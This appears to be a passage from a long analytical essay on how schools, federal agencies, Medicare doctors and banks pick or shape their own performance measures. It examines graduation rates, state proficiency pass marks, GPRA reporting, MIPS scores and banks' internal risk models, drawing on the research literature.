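Indiana used nearly the same formula as Washington but reported a graduation rate of 91%, compared with 72% on the index. The problem was in the data. Schools were supposed to count a missing pupil as a dropout unless they had evidence of a transfer, but many apparently did not. The Indianapolis Star calculated that the city's schools graduated 35% of their pupils, while the district reported 90%. The president of the city's school board admitted that once pupils left, "We don't know where the kids go."

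States then set goals for the graduation rates they had calculated. Hall lists 34 states whose goal was lower than the rate they already reported. For schools below the goal, 31 states accepted any improvement as adequate progress, four required a tenth of a percentage point, and two required no improvement. The goals normally applied only to a school's overall rate, so a school could meet them while fewer of its poor pupils graduated.

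The Education Department ended most of this freedom in October 2008 by requiring all states to use one formula for graduation rates. As Lloyd (2012) explains in *44 States Now Using the Same Grad.-Rate Formula*, the state follows each pupil who starts grade 9 and calculates the share who earn a regular diploma within four years. It adds pupils who transfer in and can remove a pupil only for a few documented reasons, such as death or a move to another state. A pupil who disappears counts as a non-graduate.

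The reported graduation rate fell from 73% to 59% in the District of Columbia and by about 14 points in Georgia, both of which had used the leaver rate. Oregon's class of 2008-09 had a rate of 85% under the old formula and 66% under the new one, which is the cleanest comparison because the pupils are the same. Florida already tracked cohorts, but its new rate was still 9.5 points below the one it was using to judge schools, because the federal rules on transfers and diplomas were also stricter.

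In 2010-11, the first year states reported graduation rates using a common measure, 26 states had lower rates than before and 24 had the same or higher rates, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *States Report New High School Graduation Rates Using More Accurate, Common Measure*. The department warned against reading these changes as progress or decline. The changes also do not show that only 26 states had ever inflated their rates, because some had moved to a cohort formula years earlier.

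The new rule still left some choices to states, such as what counts as a regular diploma. Kansas records a pupil who leaves for an unaccredited home school as a dropout, but Indiana does not. The rule also took time to carry out, because a state needs at least four years of data on individual pupils. Idaho and Kentucky got extensions, and Alabama trained school secretaries in data entry. With better records, some states found that pupils they had counted as dropouts were only missing from the files.

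*Is the rise in high school graduation rates real?* (Harris, Liu and colleagues, 2023) estimates that graduation rates rose by 10 to 18 percentage points over two decades. Education Next's *Is the High School Graduation Rate Really Going Up?* notes that reports of states, districts and schools gaming the numbers followed the increases. Harris wrote in Brookings' *Are America's Rising High School Graduation Rates Real* that an illusory rise seemed especially plausible because schools were under pressure and controlled the data.

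In the initial working paper, *Is the Rise of High School Graduation Rates Real?*, Harris, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested whether the Act raised graduation rates by comparing districts within the same state according to how close they were to the state's graduation threshold. Districts in the same state share a formula, so a change of formula should affect them alike, but the threshold puts much more pressure on some than on others. The researchers concluded that the Act did raise graduation rates.

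That comparison cannot separate better teaching from gaming, because a district under pressure has reason to do both. Harris and colleagues therefore looked for gaming directly. In Louisiana they examined "credit recovery" courses, which let pupils make up a class they have failed. The courses became more common, which is consistent with some lowering of standards, but the effect was far too small to explain the rise in graduation. Other tactics could raise the rate of a single school or district without raising the national one. For example, moving a struggling pupil to another school's roll raises one school's rate and lowers the other's. Harris and colleagues concluded that the national rise reflects some strategic behaviour and also a substantial real gain.

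The credit-recovery evidence comes from one state, and schools elsewhere may have used such courses more freely. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that every improvement under pressure is fake. Graduation goals were weak in most states, yet they seem to have helped pupils in districts that fell below them.

### Mapping the pass mark for "proficient"

The most important choice the Act left to the states was the score at which a pupil counted as proficient. Each state had its own test, so nobody could compare scores between states directly, and a state where 80% of pupils were proficient might have had good schools or an easy test.

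The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal agency, runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Samples of pupils in grades 4 and 8 in every state take this test in reading and mathematics. NAEP provides a common measure across states because its questions and scale are the same everywhere and no state can change them.

NCES uses NAEP to estimate how demanding each state's pass mark is. Its report *Mapping 2005 State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2007) describes the method.

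1. Take the state's schools that took part in NAEP, and work out what share of their pupils passed the state's own test.
2. Estimate how NAEP scores are spread among pupils in the same schools.
3. Find the NAEP score that the same share of pupils reached or exceeded. This is the state's "NAEP equivalent".
4. Calculate a margin of error for that score.

The NAEP equivalent of a state's pass mark is the score y at which 1 − F(y) = p, where p is the share of pupils who passed the state test and F(y) is the share who scored below y on NAEP. In an example from *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (Yee and Cramer, 2026), 70% of a state's pupils pass the state test and the top 70% on NAEP scored 241 or more, so the equivalent is 241. If the state then made its test easier and 85% passed, but pupils knew no more than before, their NAEP scores would not change and the equivalent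 would fall to the score that 85% of them reached. That would be about 223 if NAEP scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 35 points.

The same arithmetic could match the share of pupils who pass a reading test to a point in the distribution of pupils' heights, though the two are unrelated. NCES's *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2011) therefore includes a check on whether the two tests measure similar things. Statisticians use the mapped score to predict the share of pupils passing in each school, then compare it with the share the state reported. If the errors account for more than half of the variation between schools, they flag the result as unreliable. Some testing experts doubt the method. Andrew Ho of Harvard told Viadero (2009), in *NCES Finds States Lowered 'Proficiency' Bar*, that mapping is misleading when two tests measure different things,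 and that "You can map anything onto NAEP."

In the first results, for 2005, the highest and lowest state pass marks were 60 to 80 NAEP points apart, depending on the grade and subject. Bandeira de Mello, Blankenship and McLaughlin (2009) found in *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales* that differences in pass marks explained about 70% of the variation between states in the share of pupils rated proficient in 2007. A state's proficiency rate therefore reflected its test more than its schools. In grade 4 reading, 31 states had a pass mark below NAEP's "Basic" level, which means partial mastery.

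A pass mark below NAEP's higher "Proficient" level is weaker evidence of leniency, because NAEP uses the term to mean competency over challenging material, while many states use it to mean work at grade level. James Harvey of the National Superintendents Roundtable, an association of school leaders, told K-12 Dive that the NAEP standard was "unrealistically high". His group had estimated that only Singapore, South Korea and Japan would have at least half of their grade 8 pupils reach it in mathematics. NCES says that its mapping does not make NAEP's levels more valid than a state's. Changes in a state's pass mark over time are more informative, because the dispute over what "proficient" should mean does not affect them.

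### Did states race to the bottom?

A popular explanation for low pass marks was a "race to the bottom", in which states made their tests easier as the 2014 deadline approached. Mark Schneider, who ran NCES from 2005 to 2008, told Viadero that many states were clearly changing the bar so that more pupils would count as proficient.

Statisticians could check this using the mapping studies. They looked separately at states that had substantially changed their tests, and counted each combination of grade and subject as one case, so a single state could supply up to four. The table gives the totals.

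| Period | Cases where the state changed its test | Pass mark fell | Pass mark rose | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2007 | 58 | 26 | 12 | 20 |
| 2007 to 2009 | 34 | 5 | 21 | 8 |
| 2005 to 2009 | 79 | 40 | 25 | 14 |

Between 2005 and 2007, states lowered their pass marks more than twice as often as they raised them. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The evidence is weaker than this suggests because the cases are not independent. For example, Wyoming's pass mark appeared to drop in both subjects and both grades, so one decision produced four cases. Almost all of the imbalance was in grade 8, where 16 pass marks fell and three rose. In grade 4, ten fell and nine rose. The deadline applied equally to both grades, so it cannot explain this difference on its own.

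Officials gave other reasons for the changes. Peggy Carr of NCES pointed out that a state with a new test needs a new pass mark, whatever its motives. Wyoming's testing coordinator said the state's old system held schools to a high standard but had no consequences for those that fell short. For the new system, panels of teachers considered what grade-level work should look like. This explanation may well be true, but the change may also have been part of a race to the bottom, since the state lowered its standard when it introduced consequences.

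Ho offered a different explanation. He said most states had not changed their pass marks, and scores on their tests were simply rising faster than scores on NAEP. If teachers teach to the state test, more pupils pass it while their NAEP scores stay the same, so the pass mark's NAEP equivalent drops without any official decision. This can't explain many of the 26 cases, because they all come from states that had changed their tests. It fits better in states that kept their tests from 2007 to 2009. In 17 to 22 of 40 such states, depending on the grade and subject, state test results improved more than NAEP results or worsened less. The pattern was weaker between 2005 and 2007, when state results looked better than NAEP's in 27 cases, worse in 19 and about the same in 42.

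The timing of the changes is the biggest problem for the race-to-the-bottom explanation. If the deadline was driving states to lower their standards, they should have lowered them faster as it came closer. From 2007 to 2009, states that changed their tests raised the pass mark in 21 cases and lowered it in five. This group was much smaller, with eight or nine states per subject. There were still more decreases than increases over the whole period from 2005, but a steady race to the bottom would not have reversed partway through.

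Over the next decade most states raised their standards. Yee and Cramer compared grade 4 reading standards in 48 states. In 2013 only 22 of them set the pass mark at NAEP's Basic level or higher, and by 2019, 47 did. The gap between the most and least demanding states fell from 76 points to 38.

Carr thought that states were raising their standards because they could now see how they compared with other states. If she is right, publishing comparisons on a common scale did more than the law itself to keep states from setting low standards. But other things changed during the same years. Groups of states adopted shared tests, and a state cannot quietly lower the pass mark on a test it shares with others. The federal government began granting waivers from parts of the Act, and Congress replaced it in 2015, dropping the goal of making every pupil proficient by a fixed date. With less at stake,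 officials had less reason to choose an easy test, so standards may also have risen because the pressure holding them down had eased. The mapping studies do not show which explanation is correct.

Some states have lowered their pass marks again more recently. The think tank FutureEd describes several cases in *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States*. Oklahoma officials reported that the share of grade 4 pupils proficient in reading had risen by 24 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, but did not mention that the state had lowered its pass marks. A local news organisation obtained state records showing that, without the change, the 2024 scores would have been the same as in 2023 or slightly lower. Oklahoma's reading results on NAEP declined. New York lowered its pass marks in 2023 and then announced gains on all its tests, while its proficiency rates fell on half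 of the NAEP tests. Wisconsin also reported higher proficiency after lowering its pass marks, while most of its NAEP scores fell.

Massachusetts did not change its standard. The share of its grade 4 pupils proficient in reading fell from 52% in 2019 to 36% in 2024 on the state's test, and from 45% to 40% on NAEP. A reader who compared only the states' own announcements would have thought that Oklahoma's schools were recovering quickly and Massachusetts's were declining sharply.

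The newest mapping data also show the loosening. Alaska, Oklahoma and Wisconsin together had seven pass marks at NAEP's Proficient level in Yee and Cramer's 2022 results, but none in NCES's preliminary 2024 results. The preliminary method is cruder, and last time the final version changed the results for 11 states, so a few of these pass marks may move back. Other states raised their standards, and the number with a grade 8 reading standard at the Proficient level rose from six in 2022 to ten in 2024. Nearly all states remained at the Basic level or above in every grade and subject.

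These states lowered their pass marks after pupils' scores fell during the pandemic, even though they had no 2014 deadline to meet. FutureEd notes that several states had also modified or replaced their tests, so some of the changes may have had ordinary technical reasons. But Oklahoma's officials announced the higher scores without mentioning the lower pass mark, and a technical reason would not justify that omission.

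## Reachable measures in place of outcomes: US federal agencies and doctors

Oklahoma's officials lowered the standard, but they were still testing whether children could read. An organisation can also switch to reporting a different measure, usually one it is fairly sure it can achieve. Government agencies and doctors have a particular reason to do this, because laws require them to show results they only partly control, such as cleaner land or healthier patients.

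Public management researchers distinguish outcomes from outputs. An outcome is the change a programme exists to bring about, such as fewer deaths at sea. An output is something the organisation itself produces, such as boat inspections.

### How an output takes over

Proxy substitution in a public agency typically goes through four steps.

1. The agency has to report on an outcome that is slow to appear, expensive to measure or partly outside its control.
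2. Staff propose an output that they can count and that plausibly contributes to the outcome.
3. Managers set a target for the output, and budgets and careers come to depend on it.
4. The outcome drops out of the report, and readers take a rise in the output as evidence that the outcome has improved.

In the early 1990s the US Coast Guard judged its work on marine safety by counting inspections of vessels such as tugs, and it is reasonable to think that inspections prevent accidents. According to Kamensky's *Managing Performance*, a new law then encouraged it to count accidents, injuries and deaths. When it investigated their causes, it found that most accidents came from human error and few from faulty equipment, so it moved its effort from inspecting boats to training crews. The death rate in the towing industry fell by 70% between 1990 and 1995. The law dates from 1993, so it cannot explain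 the whole fall. But counting inspections would not have shown the Coast Guard that human error caused most accidents.

Officials who have missed outcome targets for reasons outside their control have a legitimate reason to prefer targets they can control. In the late 1990s, for example, the Department of Labor negotiated targets with each state for a job-training programme, based on the previous year's results. When the 2000 recession came, states began to miss their targets for reasons unrelated to the training.

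### A law under which agencies grade themselves

The law that influenced the Coast Guard was the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 (GPRA). It requires each federal agency to write a strategic plan covering several years, an annual plan with measurable goals, and an annual report comparing its results with those goals. An agency that misses a goal must explain why. The Act calls for measures of both outputs and outcomes, but the agency chooses the measures, sets the targets, collects most of the data and writes the report. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, reviews the plans. Ho and colleagues note that OMB took on this job while its management staff was shrinking and agencies were under pressure from another federal law to collect less data from the public.

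*Capture, Accountability, and Regulatory Metrics* (Shapiro and Steinzor, 2008) argued that agencies had responded to the Act by choosing goals that ensured they could "pass" their own grading criteria. Shapiro and Steinzor blame the link between performance and budgets. Congress wanted the Act to expose waste, so an agency that admitted failure could expect a cut, even if it had failed for lack of money. The Act tells agencies to describe the resources they need and the outside factors that could keep them from meeting their goals, but an agency that fears a cut is unlikely to be frank about either.

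The main example is Superfund, the programme under which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cleans up toxic waste sites. The EPA had been measuring progress by the number of sites it removed from its national priority list. In 1990 it adopted "construction completion" as its main indicator, arguing that the older measure did not reflect its progress at sites where it had already greatly reduced the danger. A site counts as complete when the physical work is finished, even if it does not yet meet the final clean-up goals. The main indicator was therefore already a proxy, though the EPA had a fair argument for it and explained the change publicly.

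Congress let the industry taxes that paid for much of Superfund expire in 1995, and the fund gradually ran down. Construction completions fell from 87 in 2000 to 47 in 2001 and 21 in 2007. According to Shapiro and Steinzor, neither the EPA's strategic plan for 2006 to 2011 nor its 667-page performance report for 2007 mentions the expired taxes or gives the number of completions. In the plan, the agency instead promises that every region will score at least 95% on its criteria for emergency readiness, without saying what the criteria are. It also promises 975 short-term "removal actions", which can be as simple as putting up a fence. That is about 162 a year, fewer than the 175 it carried out in 2005.

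The omission is more telling than the fall, which may have happened because the remaining sites were harder to clean. The EPA was still publishing the completion figures on its website, where Shapiro and Steinzor found them. Yet it left its own preferred measure out of the evaluation that Congress had asked for.

Their second example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the painkiller Vioxx, which the manufacturer withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Drug companies had been paying fees to the agency since 1992, but the agency could spend the money only on reviewing new drugs and had to keep up its own spending on those reviews. By 2002 the FDA's drug centre was spending 74% of its budget on new drugs and 6% on the office that monitored the safety of drugs already on the market. Shapiro and Steinzor found no hint of this imbalance in the agency's plans and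 reports. The 2003 plan focused on speeding up the development of new products and making drug factories cheaper to run.

Two cases are too few to show how common the practice was. Shapiro and Steinzor want stronger regulation and chose the cases to illustrate their argument, and Steinzor had co-written earlier reports criticising both agencies. Evidence on the government as a whole comes mainly from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

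### What auditors found across the government

GAO's *Managing for Results* (2013), written after two decades of GAO reviews of agencies' measures, describes the same difficulties in almost every kind of programme. Results depend on things outside the agency's control, some take many years to appear, and the data are often late, incomplete or wrong. For instance, the Transportation Security Administration reviewed one of its computer systems by surveying customer satisfaction, but did not measure whether the system did what the agency had bought it to do. The Federal Aviation Administration had a goal for reducing aircraft noise and gave airports grants to help reduce it, but progress towards the goal did not reflect what the grants achieved.

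Other agencies did better. The Federal Railroad Administration set targets for train accidents per million miles travelled, broken down by cause, such as human error or defective track. The housing department collected figures on buildings' energy use before and after it paid to refit them. Both agencies could count an outcome within a year or so and divide it by a natural unit, neither of which is possible for a programme of basic research.

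The type of programme may therefore explain some of the preference for outputs. Ellig's statistical study *Has GPRA Increased the Availability and Use of Performance Information?* (2009) found that managers in agencies that spent more of their budgets on regulation were somewhat more likely to have output measures, but no more likely to have outcome measures. He suggests that regulatory agencies find it easy to count regulations. The output result is only marginally significant, but the four steps would predict it.

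### An outside examiner: PART

President George W. Bush's administration tried to force agencies to adopt better measures. Between 2002 and 2008 OMB rated most federal programmes with the Program Assessment Rating Tool, or PART. It had about 25 questions, and results made up half of the score. OMB's examiners could reject a programme's measures, and a programme without acceptable ones was rated "results not demonstrated", however good its work was. About half of the programmes in the first round got that rating.

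The agencies still proposed most of the measures, but they now had to persuade an examiner who controlled part of the budget process. The White House's list of the best ones, *Examples of Performance Measures*, gives a sense of what this pressure achieved. The meat inspection service adopted the rate of illness from meat, poultry and eggs as its long-term measure, using estimates from the government's disease-control agency instead of its own records. To allow for outside factors while still measuring an outcome, a programme that invests in poor areas counted the jobs its projects created and took off 25%, because a study had found that its money was responsible for only three-quarters of them.

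Other entries on the list are weaker. For patents, the Patent and Trademark Office measured the average processing time and the cost per application, but not whether the patents it granted were deserved. An examiner could improve both figures by reading applications less carefully. A rural telephone programme classed the share of subscribers who received new or improved service as an outcome, but it calculated the figure from the number of subscribers its new loans would support, which is closer to an output. The goal for AIDS vaccine research was "By 2010, develop an HIV/AIDS vaccine". Researchers did not meet it, but that is little evidence of how well the programme was run, because an agency cannot control when a discovery is made.

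PART depended on the administration's support, and President Obama's administration stopped using it. The quality of its measures was also limited by how well OMB's examiners understood each programme, and they knew less about patents than the patent office did.

### The 2010 amendments

Congress revised the process in the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010, which required agencies to name a few priority goals, put an official in charge of each, review progress every quarter and publish updates on a central website. The government also had to set goals that cut across agencies. The law calls for a "balanced set" of indicators covering customer service, efficiency, outputs and outcomes, but only "as appropriate", and the agency still judges what is appropriate.

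The amendments changed how often officials discussed their measures more than which measures they chose. In late 2012 and early 2013, GAO surveyed a sample of 4,391 federal managers, 69% of whom responded, and found little improvement in how much they used performance information. Fewer managers than before said their top leaders were strongly committed to achieving results. A council of officials whose duties included sharing solutions to common problems had not yet systematically studied why agencies found performance hard to measure. Two years later, GAO's *Managing for Results* (2015) called progress uneven and reported that about 80% of its 69 recommendations had not yet been carried out. Nearly all of the 22 agencies that held the new reviews in person said the reviews had helped them make progress on their goals, though they were again judging themselves.

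### A processing target at Social Security

A recent example of an output used in place of an outcome comes from the Social Security Administration, which decides whether people who can no longer work qualify for disability benefits. The outcome that matters is a correct decision within a reasonable time. As Ho and colleagues describe, the agency's recent performance plan emphasizes time, with a headline target of processing initial claims in 215 days. The plan repeatedly mentions automation as a way to clear the backlog, and the agency has listed a machine-learning tool that identifies high-risk claims. But the plan includes very little about how the agency will measure the accuracy of those automated steps.

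The plan does have a separate goal for accuracy, measured by how much the agency overpays and underpays in total. That figure would not show whether a faster process made more mistakes on a particular kind of claim, or which claimants those mistakes affected. Ho and colleagues trace the gap to the Act, which lets an agency set each measure without asking whether success on one comes at the expense of another.

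This is a narrower failing than having no check on decisions. The agency has long reviewed samples of disability decisions, and federal law requires it to check, before paying, at least half of the claims that state offices propose to allow. White House guidance also tells agencies to test AI systems that they use for important decisions. But managers who have to answer publicly for the 215-day figure, and not for the error rate on the same claims, will worry about the 215 days first. Economists predict this effect when employers reward only the task that is easier to measure.

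### Evidence that self-reporting helped

Ellig's study is the best evidence on the other side. It tests whether the Act did any good inside agencies, even if the public reports were flattering. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University, where he worked, scored the annual reports of the 24 largest agencies. In 2000 and 2007, GAO asked managers in the same agencies whether they had various kinds of performance measure and what they used them for. Ellig combined the two sources into 46 observations and controlled for factors such as agency size, programme type and how committed managers thought their leaders were.

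In agencies with better reports, more managers said they had measures of all five kinds that GAO asked about. Report scores ranged from 17 to 55, and a score 10 points higher was associated with an increase of about 4 percentage points in the share of managers who had outcome measures, which averaged 50%. Managers in agencies with better reports also used the information more for six of nine purposes, including setting priorities and allocating resources. The three exceptions were setting expectations for staff, rewarding them and managing contracts. Ellig points out that the Act does not prominently mention those three, which makes it more plausible that the Act itself had an effect.

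Well-run agencies may both write good reports and use data, without one causing the other, and Ellig's control for leadership only partly accounts for this. The data on use come from managers' own accounts. The scorecard also gave points for evidence that an agency's leaders used performance information, so part of the score overlaps with what Ellig was trying to explain. GAO found little change over time in how much managers used the information, while Ellig mainly compares agencies with one another.

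Still, his result is compatible with Shapiro and Steinzor's, because an agency can develop useful measures for its own managers while choosing safer ones for Congress. A manager who sees that a programme is failing can try to fix it, but has little to gain from telling the committee that sets the budget.

### Difficulty or evasion?

Reporting an output is weak evidence of bad faith, because an honest agency with a hard job would often do the same. What the agency already knew is better evidence. In 2011, GAO found that the Federal Transit Administration had no specific goals for the results of its safety work on urban railways. But the agency did not yet have the power to regulate the safety of those railways, and its accident database was unreliable. The EPA, by contrast, had chosen its own measure and had years of figures for it.

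Timing also helps show why an agency changed its measures. An agency that drops a measure just after the results turn bad has more to explain than one that never had the measure, while an agency that replaces a measure while its results are good probably has a technical reason. An agency that reports its number of inspections and admits that nobody yet knows their effect on accidents is using a proxy honestly, and the proxy has fully replaced the outcome only when the agency stops admitting this.

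None of this proves that officials meant to hide the missing figure, since they may believe in the output they chose, especially after a few years of praise for it. The public is equally misinformed either way, so a legislature can reasonably demand the figure without first establishing intent.

### Doctors who choose from a list

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, scores doctors under the Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS), which Congress created in 2015 and which began scoring in 2017. Each clinician gets a score from 0 to 100 for quality, cost, use of electronic records and "improvement activities", and Medicare raises or lowers their payments two years later. Most clinicians choose six quality measures from a list of roughly 200 or more. At least one must be an outcome measure or, if none fits, another measure that Medicare considers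 a high priority. Many of the other measures on the list record processes, such as whether the doctor asked about smoking.

The regulator has approved every measure on the list, so doctors can't make up meaningless ones. But they can choose the ones they already do well on, and if they report more than six, Medicare counts the six with the highest scores. Suppose a doctor reports twelve equally accurate measures whose errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Counting the best six raises the average score by about three-quarters of the errors' standard deviation, with no change in care.

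The pass mark was also very low at first. In 2017 it was 3 points out of 100, which a doctor could reach by submitting a single measure once. Medicare's published results for that year give a median score of about 89, and 93% of clinicians earned a bonus. The pass mark rose to 15 in 2018, but the median rose to 99.6 and 98% earned a bonus. Penalties on low scorers pay for most of the ordinary bonuses, so having few low scorers left little money for them. A perfect score in the first year raised a doctor's payments by only 1.88%, even with an extra $500 million a year Congress had set aside for top performers.

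The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, an independent body that advises Congress, voted 14 to 2 in January 2018 to recommend abolishing the system. In its report that March, the commission argued that scores were not comparable because each clinician chose different measures, that many of the measures had little to do with patients' outcomes, and that individual doctors had too few cases for reliable results. Reporting was costing clinicians more than $1 billion a year. The commission proposed that doctors join voluntary groups instead. Medicare would judge every group on the same measures, such as avoidable hospital admissions, which it could calculate from its own payment records. Congress did not adopt the plan. One weakness of the plan was that some doctors, such as dermatologists, have little influence on whether a group's patients go into hospital with heart failure.

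In 2022, Amelia Bond and colleagues published a test of the scores in the medical journal *JAMA*. They compared the 2019 scores of 80,246 primary care doctors with measures that the doctors had not chosen, which they calculated from Medicare's records on 3.4 million of the doctors' patients. Doctors who scored 30 or below did worse than those who scored 75 or above on three of five process measures. For example, 58% of the low scorers' eligible patients had a mammogram, compared with 70% of the high scorers' patients. The low scorers did slightly better on the other two, flu vaccination and tobacco screening.

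The results on outcomes were mixed. Low scorers' patients had more hospital admissions than high scorers' patients (255 per 1,000, against 225) but fewer emergency visits (308 against 316), and rates of four other kinds of admission did not differ significantly. Bond and colleagues also ranked the doctors on all the outcomes combined. Among low scorers, 19% were in the best fifth, and among high scorers, 21% were in the worst fifth. If the score had been unrelated to outcomes, both figures would have been about 20%.

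The scores had some meaning, given the gap in hospital admissions and mammograms, but they probably also reflected doctors' ability to handle paperwork and the kind of patients they saw. Low scorers whose patients did well were treating sicker and poorer people than low scorers with bad outcomes were.

The same study shows why a regulator might hesitate to judge doctors on outcomes alone. It had about 42 patients per doctor. At an average rate of 225 admissions per 1,000 patients, a doctor with 42 patients would expect nine or ten admissions a year, but chance alone will often move that to six or twelve. The doctor's measured rate could then be anywhere from about 150 to 300 per 1,000, a range five times as wide as the gap between the low and high scorers. Process measures are popular partly because doctors can control them and they vary less by chance.

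Medicare has since raised the pass mark in stages, reaching 75 by 2022, and rules issued in late 2025 keep it there through 2028. The extra money for top performers has ended. Since 2023, clinicians have also had the option of "MIPS Value Pathways", which offer a short list of related measures for a specialty or condition. A doctor on a pathway picks four measures instead of six, and Medicare calculates a fifth on the health of the doctor's patients. This leaves less room for selection and makes doctors in the same field easier to compare. However, the pathways were still optional under the rules for 2026, so a doctor who expected to do badly on one could keep choosing from the long list.

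## Banks that model their own risk

Medicare has doctors choose measures from a list it wrote, but bank regulators let the largest banks build their own, subject to approval. A bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default in the next twelve months, and the estimate helps determine how much of the loan it must fund with shareholders' money. Researchers can later check whether the estimates were too low by counting how many borrowers defaulted in that time.

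### How a lower estimate saves capital

A bank's capital is the money that belongs to its shareholders, not the money it has borrowed from depositors and others. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with more of it can survive more bad loans. Shareholders often prefer to put less of it at risk, partly because they expect governments to rescue a failing bank. Regulators therefore set a minimum level of capital.

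The international standards come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors. Its first accord, in 1988, gave each broad class of asset a fixed risk weight, which was 100% for a loan to a company. A bank multiplied each asset by its weight, added up the results to get its "risk-weighted assets", and needed capital of at least 8% of that total. A €100 million loan to a company therefore required €8 million of capital, however risky the company was. Riskier companies pay more interest, so the rule encouraged banks to lend to them.

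The second accord, Basel II, took effect in Germany in 2007. Banks could keep the fixed weights for companies or apply to use the internal ratings-based approach, in which the weight depends on the bank's own estimate of the borrower's probability of default. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose in a default. Regulators accepted this discretion because banks know their borrowers better than any outsider does. Supervisors had to approve each model first, and the bank had to show it had used the model internally for at least three years.

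A small change in a bank's estimate of default risk can greatly reduce the capital it must hold. If a company has a 0.54% chance of defaulting within a year, an unsecured €100 million loan to it has a risk weight of about 76% under the Basel II formula and requires €6.09 million of capital. If the bank's model puts the chance at 0.38%, the weight drops to about 65% and the requirement to €5.19 million, which is 15% less. Nobody could tell from one loan which estimate was right. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so cutting an estimate from 0.53% to 0.06% reduces the capital by more than two-thirds, from €6.1 million to €1.9 million.

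### The same borrower under two rules

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested the German banks' estimates with the central bank's register of loans of €1.5 million or more. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, the 45 that adopted the new approach were the largest and accounted for about half the loans. They had to move nearly all their loans to the new approach, but they did so one portfolio at a time over several years, as supervisors approved each model. In the meantime, the same bank had loans under both approaches and reported default probabilities for both groups, but only the estimates for loans under the new approach affected its capital.

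| Loans of the 45 banks, 2008 to 2012 | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Capital depends on the bank's estimate | 1.76% | 2.59% |
| Capital depends on a fixed weight | 2.62% | 2.17% |

Defaults were almost 50% higher than predicted on loans where a low estimate let the bank hold less capital, while banks slightly overestimated defaults on loans where it did not. The 2009 recession cannot explain the difference, because both groups of loans went through it and the gap appeared in every year.

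The banks might have moved a different kind of borrower to the new approach first. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, with one loan under each approach. The two banks' estimates of a company's default risk should have been close, because a German company that defaults on one loan normally counts as in default on all of them. But the estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement. Poor models probably don't explain the gap, because supervisors approved the better models first.

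The banks do not seem to have lowered the estimates on their existing loans, since a portfolio's estimates did not change significantly when it moved to the new approach. Most of the underestimation was in new lending. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Loans under fixed weights showed no such difference.

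Behn and colleagues suggest that bank staff may have left out unfavourable "soft" information that the models partly rely on, such as doubts about a company's managers. Competition for loans could also explain the optimistic estimates without anyone intending them. The bank with the most optimistic estimate of a company can offer it the best terms, so it tends to win the loan and end up with borrowers that its model overrates. This is like the hospital that reports the best of its ten scores, except that competition selects the estimate.

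### Whether the banks knew

The banks charged these borrowers higher interest rates, which suggests that they did not believe their own low estimates. The average rate was 8.8% on loans under the new approach and 7.9% on the others. For the same company in the same year, the rate was 1 to 2 percentage points higher on the loan that the bank had reported as safer.

This suggests that the people who priced the loans saw more risk than the bank reported. But the register does not record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayment patterns and company accounts, and the comparison within companies rests on only 1,677 observations. Interest rates also depend on things besides risk, such as how easily a customer can switch lenders. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. They point out that a systematic bias is harder for supervisors to spot because they do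 not see the interest rates either and examine models one at a time.

For the same company in the same year, banks with less capital reported a lower probability of default than banks with more. The underestimation disappeared in the quarter of loans made by the banks with the most capital.

### Banks that are short of capital

Banks with less capital also gave lower risk estimates for loans they shared with other banks. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the estimates that 15 banks gave US regulators for nearly 15,000 such loans between 2010 and 2013. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median for the same loan, and another's were 69% above it. For each percentage point less capital a bank had relative to its risk-weighted assets, its estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the typical estimate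 of 0.7%.

The link remained when Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as greater willingness to take risks. It was weaker for companies with publicly traded shares, where outsiders have more information and a bank has less room for judgement. But the study does not compare the estimates with actual defaults, so it shows only that some banks were more optimistic than others. Some of the banks were also still preparing to use their estimates to calculate capital requirements.

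Behn and colleagues find the largest bias among the safest borrowers, while Plosser and Santos find it among the riskier ones. Both teams interpret their results as a sign that banks were saving capital. The link between the bias and low capital is better evidence of that motive, because both studies find it.

Trading gives a faster check on banks' risk estimates. Banks estimate their "value at risk", usually the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100, and regulators base a capital requirement on it. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted how often large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada lost more than their estimate between 2002 and 2013. If the estimates were accurate, this should happen to a bank about 0.63 times per quarter. The average was close to this, at 0.54, but it combines 0.09 in the calm years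 before 2007 with 1.52 in 2007 to 2009.

When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. Any extra risk-taking by weak banks should not cause more breaches, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher value at risk. But the banks that lost capital in the crisis could have had worse models, so Begley and colleagues also compared banks on either side of a threshold in the rules. A bank with up to four breaches in a year faces no penalty. With five or more, it faces closer supervision and usually a higher capital requirement. A bank that has just reached five breaches already faces much of the penalty, so it has less to lose from further underreporting. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Any difference in model quality between banks with four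 breaches and banks with five is probably too small to explain this.

### Models against fixed weights

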